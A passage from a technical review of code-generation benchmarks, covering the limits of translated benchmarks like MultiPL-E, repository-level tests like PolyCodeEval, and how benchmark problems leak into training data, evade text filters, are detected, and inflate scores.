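Rust programmers spend much of their effort deciding which part of a program owns a piece of data and which parts may borrow it. MultiPL-E's Rust signatures always pass ownership to the function, so the model rarely has to make that decision. Go programmers often choose the language for its concurrency, the ability to run many tasks at once and pass messages between them. Comparing returned values doesn't show whether a function used concurrency, and none of the HumanEval problems needs it. A typical Bash script connects existing programs in a pipeline, each processing the previous one's output.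 The translated problems instead require functions that find prime numbers or sort a list, which few people would write in Bash.

Cassano and colleagues say the main threat to the validity of their results is that people use scripting languages and systems languages for very different work, while HumanEval and MBPP consist of basic exercises and simple interview questions. A high Rust score on MultiPL-E is evidence that a model knows Rust's syntax, types and common library functions, but much weaker evidence that it can write the kinds of programs people use Rust for.

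Nobody appears to have measured how much this matters. A direct test would run the same models on translated problems and on tasks typical of each language, then check whether the models rank in the same order on both. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks built on real projects. *CRUST-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can convert 100 C projects to safe Rust, using interfaces that follow Rust's ownership rules. It shows that automated tests can cover ownership, but its scores have no counterpart in MultiPL-E because the task is to convert existing code.

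*SWE-Nexus* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks from software repositories. The share of tasks solved, averaged over its combinations of model and agent software, ranged from 12.7% in JavaScript to 37.1% in Java. JavaScript had been Codex's best language on the translated HumanEval, so a ranking of languages from short exercises may not hold for larger work. The reversal doesn't prove that the translated benchmark was misleading, because the models and the tasks in each language are different.

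### How errors spread to the translations

A translated benchmark repeats the errors in the original. The task statement for HumanEval's problem 47 gives the wrong median for a list of six numbers. MultiPL-E's translator converts the examples in a docstring value by value, so it reproduces this mistake in each language. Correcting the Python version later does not fix translations that people have already downloaded.

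An error of this kind affects all the languages about equally, so it lowers the highest possible score without changing the gaps much. The effect of weak tests is less predictable, because the same inputs can catch a mistake in one language and miss it in another. ChatGPT's wrong answer to problem 58, which passed a sorted list through a set, got past the Python tests only by luck. In JavaScript the same step is harmless, since sets keep items in the order they were added. Rust's standard hash set uses a random order, so the same few tests would usually catch the mistake.

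Koohestani and colleagues criticise MultiPL-E for supporting only equality assertions, which means it can't translate, for example, a test that a function raises an error for invalid input. Improving the Python tests can therefore make the original benchmark differ more from its translations.

### PolyCodeEval: from functions to repositories

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PolyCodeEval*, start from existing software in each language instead of translating exercises. They chose 58 open-source repositories: 13 in Python, 12 in Go, and 11 each in Java, JavaScript and C++. From these they made 2,590 tasks by removing code and asking a model to write it again:

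- 2,324 tasks ask for one function, with an average length of 29 lines. The average for MBPP is 7.
- 150 ask for the contents of a whole file.
- 58 ask for a complete repository, given its directory structure and interfaces.
- Another 58 ask for the same repositories from a written description alone.

The harness puts a generated function or file back into the original repository, builds the project, and runs the relevant tests. For a complete repository, it runs tests that use only the public interfaces. As with HumanEval, an answer counts as correct only if it passes every test.

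Many of the projects came with weak tests. In the Java projects, the tests ran only 31% of the lines of code on average. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more tests, which raised average line coverage across all 58 repositories from 80% to 94%. They kept a new test only if the original code passed it, so any bug in the original counts as correct behaviour. The same model also wrote the task descriptions from the original code, and three models then reviewed the descriptions.

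These are the shares of tasks solved in full, in per cent. RepoCoder is a method that searches the repository for code related to the model's draft and then has the model try again. Codex is here the name of OpenAI's current coding agent, not the 2021 model:

| Language | Functions: GPT-5.4 alone | Functions: GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder | Files: Codex with GPT-5.4 | Repositories with structure given: Claude Code |
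|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 42.5 | 42.1 | 61.5 | 30.8 |
| Java | 33.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 18.2 |
| Go | 46.6 | 72.2 | 82.9 | 58.3 |
| C++ | 52.4 | 78.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| JavaScript | 55.0 | 77.3 | 88.5 | 45.5 |
| All | 48.8 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 31.0 |

The last three columns show the best total that any method achieved at each level. Even for single functions, these totals are far below the scores of leading models on HumanEval, where the function doesn't have to fit into a larger program.

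The main difficulty in Java was writing functions that compiled with the rest of the project. Without access to the repository, only 45% of GPT-5.4's Java functions compiled, but those that did passed 99% of their tests on average. RepoCoder raised the share that compiled to 77%. Translated HumanEval problems don't test for this weakness because their functions don't call other code in a project.

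Python, usually the easiest language on translated benchmarks, comes last in two of the four columns and second to last in a third. This doesn't show that Python is harder than Go or JavaScript, because each language has its own repositories, which differ in size, purpose and quality of tests. PolyCodeEval therefore lacks the parallel design that makes MultiPL-E's comparisons possible. Comparing two methods in the same language is safer, though a few results look like they come from faults in the set-up. With one context-selection method, for example, only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's Java functions compiled, against 43% with no repository context.

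The figures for complete repositories also rest on very few tasks. Claude Code solved 13 of the 58 from a description alone and 18 when it also had the structure. Having the structure raised the number solved in Python from one to four out of 13, but lowered it in Java from four to two out of 11. A repository counts as solved only if it passes every test, which is a severe requirement at this scale. The repositories that Claude Code built from a description alone passed 91% of their tests on average, but most failed at least one.

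## How benchmark problems get into training data and past the filters

OpenAI wrote HumanEval's problems by hand, which protected them from leaks only until it published them. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a benchmark can influence a model before the test. Training data can contain direct copies of the problems, or it can contain very similar exercises written by another model. Developers can also use the benchmark score to choose between versions of a model, which inflates the score without putting any problem into the training data.

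### Copies on GitHub

Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere searched public GitHub repositories for each HumanEval prompt. They found every prompt at least 43 times, and the median was 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset into their own projects. A developer who collects code from GitHub therefore can't keep HumanEval out of the training data just by skipping OpenAI's repository.

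Benchmark problems can also enter training data through a model's users. A company that offers a model online receives benchmark prompts from outsiders testing it. If the company later has annotators answer a sample of real requests and trains on the result, it may include benchmark problems, some of them reworded, without noticing. Matton and colleagues suspect this route because a commercial model could continue HumanEval task statements from their opening words, though the model could equally have learned them from GitHub.

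### Synthetic exercises that resemble the test

A coding exercise with a good human answer can cost dozens of dollars, so developers have models write most exercises and answers instead. In a typical pipeline, one model answers a large set of prompts and writes unit tests, and the developers keep the answers that pass. Some developers skip the testing. One of the most popular datasets, evol-instruct, has 110,000 prompts with unchecked answers from various models.

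Some of these prompts are plainly reworded HumanEval problems. For example, one HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns x if a number n is prime and y otherwise, with the example inputs 7, 34, 12 and 15, 8, 5. The closest prompt in evol-instruct rewords the description and gives a C++ signature instead of a Python one, but it keeps the function's name and all six numbers, which someone writing the problem independently would be very unlikely to choose.

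Other matches can occur without copying. MBPP and evol-instruct both include a problem about finding the perimeter of a square, as any collection of beginner exercises might. Matton and colleagues point out that the number of short, self-contained problems of this kind is limited, so a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them. A model trained on that dataset could then do well on HumanEval without having learned to solve other kinds of problems.

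### A new set of problems for comparison

Matton and colleagues built Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP) to test models on problems that can't have been in their training data. It has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval, with a median of four tests each. The annotators, who all had competitive programming experience, invented problems from scratch or took inspiration from textbooks that are not freely available online. They had to write problems that a strong Cohere model failed to solve. Reviewers checked that each problem was not easy to find with a web search, and rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. One of the problems that no model solved was to simulate the median number of cards a player must draw to reach a given total.

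Matton and colleagues then added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of Cohere's own Command R model. Its HumanEval score rose by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2, while its LBPP score did not change.

A general improvement in coding should have helped on MBPP too, since its problems are at least as easy as HumanEval's. The gain therefore looks specific to HumanEval, the benchmark whose prompts most resemble those in evol-instruct. The unchanged LBPP score is weaker evidence, because LBPP's problems are harder, so practice on simple exercises might not help with them, and because the standard error is almost 4 points at Command R's score of about 35%. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of leaked problems from that of legitimate practice on similar ones.

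### Choosing the version with the best score

Developers save many versions of a model during training and pick one to release. Matton and colleagues compare picking the version with the best HumanEval score to p-hacking, which is trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several model versions can add several points to the reported score through luck alone. Suppose ten versions are equally good, with success chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 across HumanEval's 164 problems. Each version's true average is 50%, and with one sampled answer per problem, its score has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The best of the ten will score about 55% on average. Real versions of one model tend to succeed and fail together, which would reduce the effect, but developers may also compare more than ten, which would increase it.

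Nobody outside a laboratory can see how it chose its model, so Matton and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in the rankings. They ran 28 models, all now superseded, on both benchmarks. These are seven of them, with pass@1 in per cent:

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 64 | 3 | 1 |
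| Codestral 22B | 82 | 40 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77 | 34 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 74 | 42 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 73 | 39 | 14 | 10 |

The table exaggerates the disagreement because it includes the models that moved most. Across all 28 models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.95, and no model moved more than six places. Many of the moves could be noise. Claude 3 Haiku fell six places, but only 8 points separate the models ranked 7th and 14th on LBPP.

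Mistral Large's fall is too big for that. It scored 4 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval and 14 points below it on LBPP, more than three standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons. Leaked problems or the choice of version may have raised its HumanEval score. Or Claude may simply be better at hard problems, of which HumanEval has few. LBPP is both newer and harder than HumanEval, so its scores can't separate these explanations, but scores on new problems of HumanEval's difficulty would.

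Matton and colleagues published LBPP in full, knowing that it would also leak into training data. Only models trained before its release in 2024 can be safely assumed not to have seen its problems.

### Why text filters miss reworded code

Developers try to remove test problems from training data. They usually filter by n-gram overlap, a run of n consecutive words that also appears in the benchmark. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

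Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give an example of what such filters miss. One HumanEval problem is to add up the numbers from 1 to n. CodeAlpaca, a synthetic training set, contains the same task in other words. Slightly shortened, the two solutions are:

```python
def sum_to_n(n):             # HumanEval
    return sum(range(n + 1))

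def sum_all(n):              # CodeAlpaca
    res = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        res += i
    return res
```

Two programs can do the same thing but share no long run of text, so a filter that looks for overlapping text can miss the match. Lowering the filter's overlap threshold doesn't solve the problem, because unrelated tasks can differ by a single word. Matton and colleagues compare an instruction to return true if a string is a float with one to return true if it is a verb. Checking for a float takes a line or two of Python, while checking for a verb requires knowledge of English grammar.

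To measure how badly filters do, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model reword HumanEval's problems and their solutions, changing the names, coding style and method. They also translated the problems and solutions from Python into other programming languages. They then gave several detectors 200 pairs of problems, half real matches and half random. The F1 scores below combine the share of real matches that a detector finds with the share of its reported matches that are real. A perfect detector scores 1.

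| Detector | Exact copies | Reworded Python | Translated to C | Translated to JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10 shared words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Embeddings plus GPT-4 as judge | 1 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The detector in the last row finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test problem, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is the same problem. It measures closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. In real training sets, the detector found reworded versions of 2% to 19% of HumanEval's problems.

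The zeros for shared words are partly a result of the experiment's design. The rewording procedure checks each new version with a detector such as n-gram overlap and tries again if the detector still finds a match. The zeros therefore show that someone can evade the filter on purpose, but they don't measure how often it misses a duplicate that arose by accident.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two CodeLlama models, open code models from Meta, on the rewritten problems and tested them on the original HumanEval. These are the pass@1 scores in per cent:

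| Added training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| HumanEval translated into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| HumanEval reworded in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval itself | 100 | 100 |

The 13-billion-parameter model more than doubled its score, to 81.1%, without training on the original text of any problem. Yang and colleagues report 67.0% for GPT-4. A developer who relied on n-gram overlap could have reported the 81.1% in good faith as uncontaminated. But the experiment is a worst case, because the added data consisted entirely of rewritten test problems, which make up a tiny fraction of the data in ordinary training.

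### Does translation protect a benchmark?

In MultiPL-E, Cassano and colleagues considered whether leaked answers had raised Codex's score on HumanEval. They couldn't check directly because OpenAI had not published the training data, so they compared Codex's results in Python with its results on the translated problems, which were new in 2022. If Codex had merely memorised Python solutions, it should have done much better in Python than in the other languages. It did about as well in four of them, which they took as a sign that any overlap had a negligible effect.

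The argument depends on leaked Python solutions helping only in Python. Yang and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt this. Training on C versions of the problems raised CodeLlama 13B's Python score by 12 points, and training on versions in five other languages raised it by 31, more than two thirds of the gain from reworded Python. Some of the benefit evidently carried over from one language to another. If this also happens from Python to JavaScript, leaked Python solutions would raise both scores, and we could learn little about contamination from near-equal scores.

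Yang and colleagues did not test that direction. Their experiment also had no comparison group trained on unrelated exercises in the same format, so some of the 12 points may come from ordinary practice at writing short functions. They also tested CodeLlama rather than Codex. Their results weaken Cassano and colleagues' argument but do not show that Codex's score was inflated.

Codex's lower MBPP scores outside Python are another problem for the argument. By the same reasoning, they would suggest that MBPP had leaked, but they could equally come from the translation or from the lack of worked examples in MBPP's prompts. A difference between languages has too many possible causes to show whether a benchmark has leaked.

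Any protection that translation gave in 2022 is also gone. Training data now includes HumanEval problems in other programming languages, such as the C++ version of the prime-number problem in evol-instruct, and MultiPL-E's own prompts and tests have been public for years.

### Near-duplicates in an ordinary training set

Yang and colleagues planted their reworded problems, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for ones already in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish their data. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

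They searched for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that teach a model enough to solve a test problem, even if the wording is different. For an MBPP problem about flattening a nested list, for example, they found a function that does the same job by a different method. The definition also includes examples that solve a more general task or supply the main idea. For each MBPP problem, they used embeddings to pick the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets, then had a Gemini model judge whether each match was a duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem.

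The judge behind that figure makes mistakes. In a check against hand-labelled pairs, it accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, it would accept about 27 of 500 candidates even if none were real duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs to reduce such errors. They also estimate that about 40% of the closest matches for MBPP were real duplicates, far more than the error rate could produce. The conclusion that duplicates are common is therefore sound, and unsurprising for a set of beginner exercises, though "every problem" may be slightly too strong.

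Standard filters removed almost none of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published filtering methods for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and added some designed for code. The best single method removed 0.27% of the MBPP duplicates, and all the methods together removed 0.57%. These results are better evidence against text filters than the zeros Yang and colleagues reported, because nobody had written these duplicates to evade a filter.

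To find out whether such duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the MBPP problems they used, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on HumanEval. The scores are in per cent, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points:

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, half used in training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
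| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies mainly raised scores on the copied problems, as memorisation would. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by similar amounts, to 9 points above the original 46.4% on the training half and 7 points above it on the other half. The 7-point gain is only about twice the standard error of a single score, so it could be partly chance.

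The title's "shallow generalization" refers to gains that spread to other problems in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues found this pattern with reasoning puzzles but not with code, where training on MBPP duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Training on exact copies, which also came with Claude's worked answers, lowered the HumanEval score, so the answers alone don't explain the gain. The model may have learned something useful about short Python exercises in general. If so, some of what a filter would count as contamination is hard to distinguish from teaching the model a general skill.

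The rate of duplicates in the first experiment was also unnaturally high. Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 examples per test problem, and held-out scores still rose by 10 to 11 points. But that experiment used reasoning problems, so the paper does not measure how a realistic rate affects MBPP or HumanEval scores.

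### Finding leaks when the training data is available

*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) classifies pairs of tasks as functionally identical, nearly identical, different but with shared logic, or unrelated, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer on whether a problem has leaked. For example, finding the largest number in a list and finding it along with its position are nearly identical tasks.

TRACER needs the training data and the benchmark, and works in four steps:

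1. A language model rewrites every task description in a standard form, which removes differences in length and layout.
2. Embeddings sort the pairs. Those with a similarity below 0.6 count as unrelated and those above 0.9 as identical.
3. A language model assigns each remaining pair to one of the four categories.
4. A final check removes tasks so basic that their reappearance means little.

In the published test, the second step reduced the number of pairs a language model had to judge from 171,654 to 13,489, and the cost from about $1,636 to $129.

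Di and colleagues tested TRACER on 540 pairs they had labelled by hand, drawn from three benchmarks and three synthetic training sets. Its average F1 score across the four categories was 0.91 with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.72 with Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model. When they merged the first three categories into "contaminated", TRACER scored 0.92 and three older methods scored between 0.29 and 0.65.

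Yang and colleagues' detector got the lowest of those scores, after scoring at least 0.97 in their own test. Much of the difference comes from how the two tests define contamination. The detector looks for rewordings of the same problem, but only 29 of the 265 contaminated pairs in the new test are functionally identical. It found only 17% of the 265, but every pair it reported was contaminated. Whether it failed depends on whether shared logic should count as contamination. Many people would say that a model is learning to program if it learns a method from one exercise and applies it to another.

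TRACER with GPT-5 misclassified 59 pairs. In 30 of them, the judge misidentified the core logic, for instance by relying on the story around a task instead of the method it requires. In another 22, it confused neighbouring categories, mostly nearly identical tasks and tasks with shared logic. It did worst on MBPP paired with a version of evol-instruct, with an F1 score of 0.77. MBPP's one-sentence descriptions leave little to compare, and the rewriting in evol-instruct makes the categories even harder to distinguish.

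The final check is debatable for a benchmark as simple as HumanEval. The check's instructions give finding the maximum of a list as an example of a basic operation to exclude, but *TRACER* also uses that task to illustrate functionally identical pairs. The resulting count leaves out some real duplicates on the grounds that a model could solve them anyway.

### Finding leaks from the model's answers

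Most leading laboratories don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't use TRACER on their models. Membership inference instead uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether it was trained on a particular example. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CGMIA, a version of this method for code benchmarks. It requires the model's answers and the probability the model gave each token. Only some commercial services provide these probabilities.

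CGMIA uses a second model, called a shadow model, to train a classifier that detects leaked problems. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune the shadow model on some benchmark problems and hold others back, so they know which ones it was trained on. They collect five answers to each problem and record whether each answer passes the tests, how closely it resembles the reference solution, and how predictable it was to the model. They use these records to train the classifier to tell the two groups of problems apart, then apply it to the model under investigation.

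One MBPP problem, finding the first digit of a number's factorial, illustrates what the classifier detects. DeepSeek-Coder got it wrong before fine-tuning. After training on the problem, it produced nearly the reference solution, with the variable `fact` renamed `fac` and an extra check added. CGMIA correctly flagged the problem as training data, while an older method that relied only on predictability missed it.

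Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a leaked problem gets a higher suspicion score than an unleaked one. Guessing gives 0.5. They deliberately leaked parts of eight benchmarks to four small models, and the average AUC for each model was between 0.89 and 0.95 when the shadow model was the same type as the target. With a different type, which is the realistic case for a closed model, the AUCs they list range from 0.72 to 0.90. On StarCoder-3B, whose original training data they could check for earlier leaks, the average was 0.73 even with a shadow model of the same type.

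Accuracy fell further on a real leak. Earlier researchers had found 108 problems from APPS, the set of competition problems, in the training data of StarCoder-7B. Zhao and colleagues mixed these with 108 other APPS problems. CGMIA found 65 to 69% of the known leaks, but the AUC was only 0.62 to 0.65. The reported precision implies that it also flagged roughly 40% of the other problems. Some of those may also have leaked, so the true error rate could be lower.

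That error rate would make the method hard to use on HumanEval. If 16 of the 164 problems had leaked, it would flag about 11 of them, along with about 60 that had not leaked. Zhao and colleagues also warn that CGMIA may miss code rewritten before training, because it checks for answers close to the reference solution. For the same reason, it could also miss reworded duplicates like those in Olmo 3's data.

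The CGMIA experiments included no model larger than 7 billion parameters. CGMIA treats passing the unit tests as one sign of a leak, but leading models solve nearly every HumanEval problem, whether or not they have seen it before. Many of the answers are also only a line or two long, so a correct one often has to resemble the reference solution.

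## How much leaked problems raise the scores

Proving that a benchmark problem leaked doesn't show how much the leak raised a model's score, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. A clean experiment would require training the same large model twice, with and without the leaked problems, which would be very expensive. Researchers instead study the effect indirectly by removing leaked problems from the benchmark, changing the problems, using new ones, or checking whether a model can recite the test.

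### Removing problems found in the training data

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public training sets, the Stack and the Pile, for the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP. The Stack is a collection of source code used to train the StarCoderBase models. The Pile is a mix of text and code used to train the Pythia and CodeGen-NL model families.

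Riddell and colleagues first slid a window the length of each reference solution through the training data, one character at a time. At each position they measured the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and they kept the 500 closest matches. Renaming the variables can make a copied program look quite different by this measure, so they also ran the 500 matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses that compares the structure of two programs and ignores names and indentation. Each match got the higher of its two similarity scores, and a solution counted as seen if its best match scored 100.

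Riddell and colleagues found 20 of HumanEval's 164 solutions (12.2%) in the Pile and 31 (18.9%) in the Stack, even though the Stack data had already been filtered for HumanEval text. Removing the problems found in each model's training data lowered the score of the largest StarCoderBase model from 30.5% to 22.6%, Pythia's from 9.8% to 4.2%, and CodeGen-NL's from 14.6% to 8.3%.

These drops would measure the effect of the leak only if the removed problems were as hard as the rest, but many were trivial. The solution to one is `return x + y`, and the solution to another is `return len(string)`. Any large collection of Python contains these lines, whether or not HumanEval has leaked, and almost any model that can write Python will produce them. A few of the matches are also false. The solution `abs(a % 10) * abs(b % 10)`, which multiplies the last digits of two numbers, matched the unrelated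 comparison `abs(fa - f0) < abs(fb - f0)` because the two have a similar structure.

Riddell and colleagues checked whether the seen problems were just easier by looking at how models trained on the other dataset did on them. They found 104 of MBPP's 500 test problems in the Stack, and only two of those were also in the Pile, so the check works well for MBPP. StarCoderBase, trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of those 104, below its overall score of 19.6%. The problems were evidently not easier for a model that hadn't been trained on their solutions, so exposure probably explains much of StarCoderBase's advantage on them.

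For HumanEval the check is much weaker, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile are also in the Stack, so hardly any of those problems were new to either group of models. StarCoderBase solved 80% of the problems found in the Pile but only 65% of those found in the Stack, its own training data. This would be surprising if exposure were the main reason for its success, but it would make sense if the solutions found in both datasets belong to the easiest problems.

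The paper also gives scores after removing solutions with close but imperfect matches. From these, one can work out how many HumanEval problems StarCoderBase solved at each level of similarity:

| Best match in the Stack | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 20 (65%) |
| Above 90, below 100 | 34 | 15 (44%) |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| 80 or below | 60 | 12 (20%) |

StarCoderBase scored higher on the last group than on the group above it, even though the last group has the least similar training code, so the groups must also differ in difficulty. The drop from 30.5% to 22.6% therefore combines the effects of exposure and of removing easy problems, and HumanEval's scores don't show how much each contributes.

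OpenAI published a similar check for GPT-4 in 2023 and found a much smaller effect. It removed spaces and symbols from each prompt, picked three random 50-character strings from the result, and marked the problem as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. This flagged 25% of HumanEval. Without those problems, GPT-4's score fell from 67.0% to 65.6%.

These figures imply that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems and 66% of the others. Only about 41 problems were flagged, so the difference has a standard error of roughly 8 points and is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. A text search also misses reworded copies, which leaves some leaked problems in the unflagged group and would shrink the measured difference.

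The two studies probably got different results partly because they searched for different things. OpenAI searched for task statements, and a leaked task statement doesn't necessarily come with its solution. Riddell and colleagues searched for solutions, which tends to pick out problems whose answer is a common line of code. Their method is more likely to find problems whose answers the model has seen, but also easy problems.

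### Changing the problems

Another approach keeps the subject of each problem but changes the task, so a memorised answer no longer works. Xia, Deng and Zhang (*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, 2024) had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval problems in several ways to create EvoEval, a benchmark of 828 problems. GPT-4 also wrote the reference solutions and tests, and Xia and colleagues checked the problems and solutions by hand.

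Across 51 models, scores on the five sets with changed tasks averaged 39.4% lower than on HumanEval, in relative terms. Most of this drop comes from harder tasks. Scores fell by 78.1% on problems that combine two of the originals and by 58.7% on problems with extra requirements. A model that had never seen HumanEval would also do worse on these sets, so the 39.4% drop is a poor measure of how much leaks raise scores.

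The most informative problem set for this question makes one small change to each of 100 HumanEval problems. For example, counting the vowels in a string becomes counting only the lowercase vowels. Xia and colleagues report that scores were 24.0% lower on the changed problems than on the 100 originals. The drop is only 5.0% relative to the full HumanEval, because the 100 originals were easier than average. The strongest models were less affected. Claude 3 solved 81 of the changed problems, so it lost at most 19 points.

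A model that had memorised HumanEval would tend to miss such changes and give the old answer. But counting vowels is a standard exercise, so a model could make the same mistake from general familiarity with such exercises, as Sharifloo and colleagues' models did with the brackets in problem 132. Some of the changed tasks may also be slightly harder or less natural than the originals.

Two further sets keep the same tasks but change the length of the descriptions, one making them longer and the other shorter. Models trained to follow instructions lost 3.4% of their score on the longer versions and 4.0% on the shorter ones. For a model that solves 75% of HumanEval, that is four or five problems. Base models gained slightly on both sets. Xia and colleagues suggest that the instruction-following models were fitted too closely to HumanEval's exact wording. That would make sense if the leaked problems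 were in the data used to train them to follow instructions.

What a model learns from a leaked problem can still help it when the problem is reworded, so the small losses don't mean that leaks have a small effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on reworded problems more than doubled CodeLlama's score on the originals. A model trained on the originals should likewise have an advantage on reworded versions.

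### Problems newer than the model

Problems published after developers finish collecting a model's training data avoid this difficulty. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected 612 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and August 2024 and recorded the date of each. They could then compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff.

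Some models scored lower on newer problems. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the problems published on the contest site LeetCode in May 2023, but almost none of those published in September. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

Harder contests would have lowered all the models' scores at the same time, but GPT-4o's scores fell later than DeepSeek's, and each drop came close to the model's own cutoff or release date. The size of the drops is less certain, because a two-month period has only about 40 LeetCode problems. The drops were mostly limited to LeetCode, while scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, remained fairly stable. How much a leak raises scores therefore seems to depend on where the problems come from, so the LeetCode figures can't be applied to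 HumanEval.

HumanEval can't be divided by date in this way, since all its problems were published in 2021, before any of these models. Jain and colleagues instead compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems and found a correlation of only 0.72. Base models and commercial models did about equally well on both, but many open models with further training did much better on HumanEval+. One DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy problems.

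Jain and colleagues see this as a sign of possible overfitting to HumanEval. Leaked problems in the later training data would produce this pattern, but so would extensive legitimate training on short Python exercises, which would help less with contest problems. The 34-point gap for the small DeepSeek model therefore doesn't measure how many points it gained from leaks. The study does show that a high HumanEval score from such a model poorly predicts its results on even fairly easy contest problems.

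### Vaguer and incomplete prompts

A more recent experiment found that even small changes to HumanEval's prompts can cost strong models several points. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, ran ten models on original and altered prompts from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, with one greedy answer per problem. They used GPT-5-mini to make the alterations and left the tests unchanged. These are the changes in pass@1, in percentage points:

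| Change to the prompt | HumanEval, average | HumanEval, GPT-5-mini | HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 | LiveCodeBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −9.7 | −9.7 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording and names | −7.1 | −7.3 | −6.7 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting errors | −1.5 | −3.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 96% on the original HumanEval and about 86% when a requirement was missing. This drop is, if anything, evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the original problem could fill in the missing requirement and pass. For example, one problem is to insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. In the altered version, the instruction is only to insert the number into the list, but passing the tests still requires putting it between every two elements. Memorisation should therefore make the drop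 smaller, which is why Akli and colleagues describe their measured drops as a lower bound.

The vaguer prompts are closer to a test of memory because the task is meant to stay the same. In the list problem, the function's name changes from `intersperse` to `place_between`, and the description changes too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3% on prompts that reworded the description but kept the function name, slightly above its original score. It scored 89.0% when the names changed as well.

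Akli and colleagues suggest that function names can prompt a model to recall a memorised solution. But a name like `intersperse` also describes what the function should do, so replacing it with a vaguer one removes information. Their results also vary between models. StarCoder2-15B lost 11 points when only the description changed and less than one more point when the names changed too.

The paper attributes the difference between the benchmarks mainly to repeated information in LiveCodeBench's prompts. These prompts have a long description, a list of constraints, and several examples, so a model can often recover a missing detail from another part of the prompt. A HumanEval prompt usually has one short docstring, and losing a few words can make the task ambiguous.

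A starting score close to 100% also makes a drop more likely. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only seven of the original HumanEval problems, so at most seven answers could change from wrong to right, while 157 could change from right to wrong. On LiveCodeBench, where the models fail many more problems, the vaguer wording fixed an average of 41 answers per model and broke 43, compared with 8 fixed and 20 broken on HumanEval.

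### Reciting the test

The clearest evidence of a leak is a model writing out benchmark problems that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports a test for this on four recent Chinese base models. For HumanEval, the researchers gave each model three solved examples and one problem to solve. They removed the stop sequences so that the model continued past its answer to a fixed length, and searched the extra text for other HumanEval problems.

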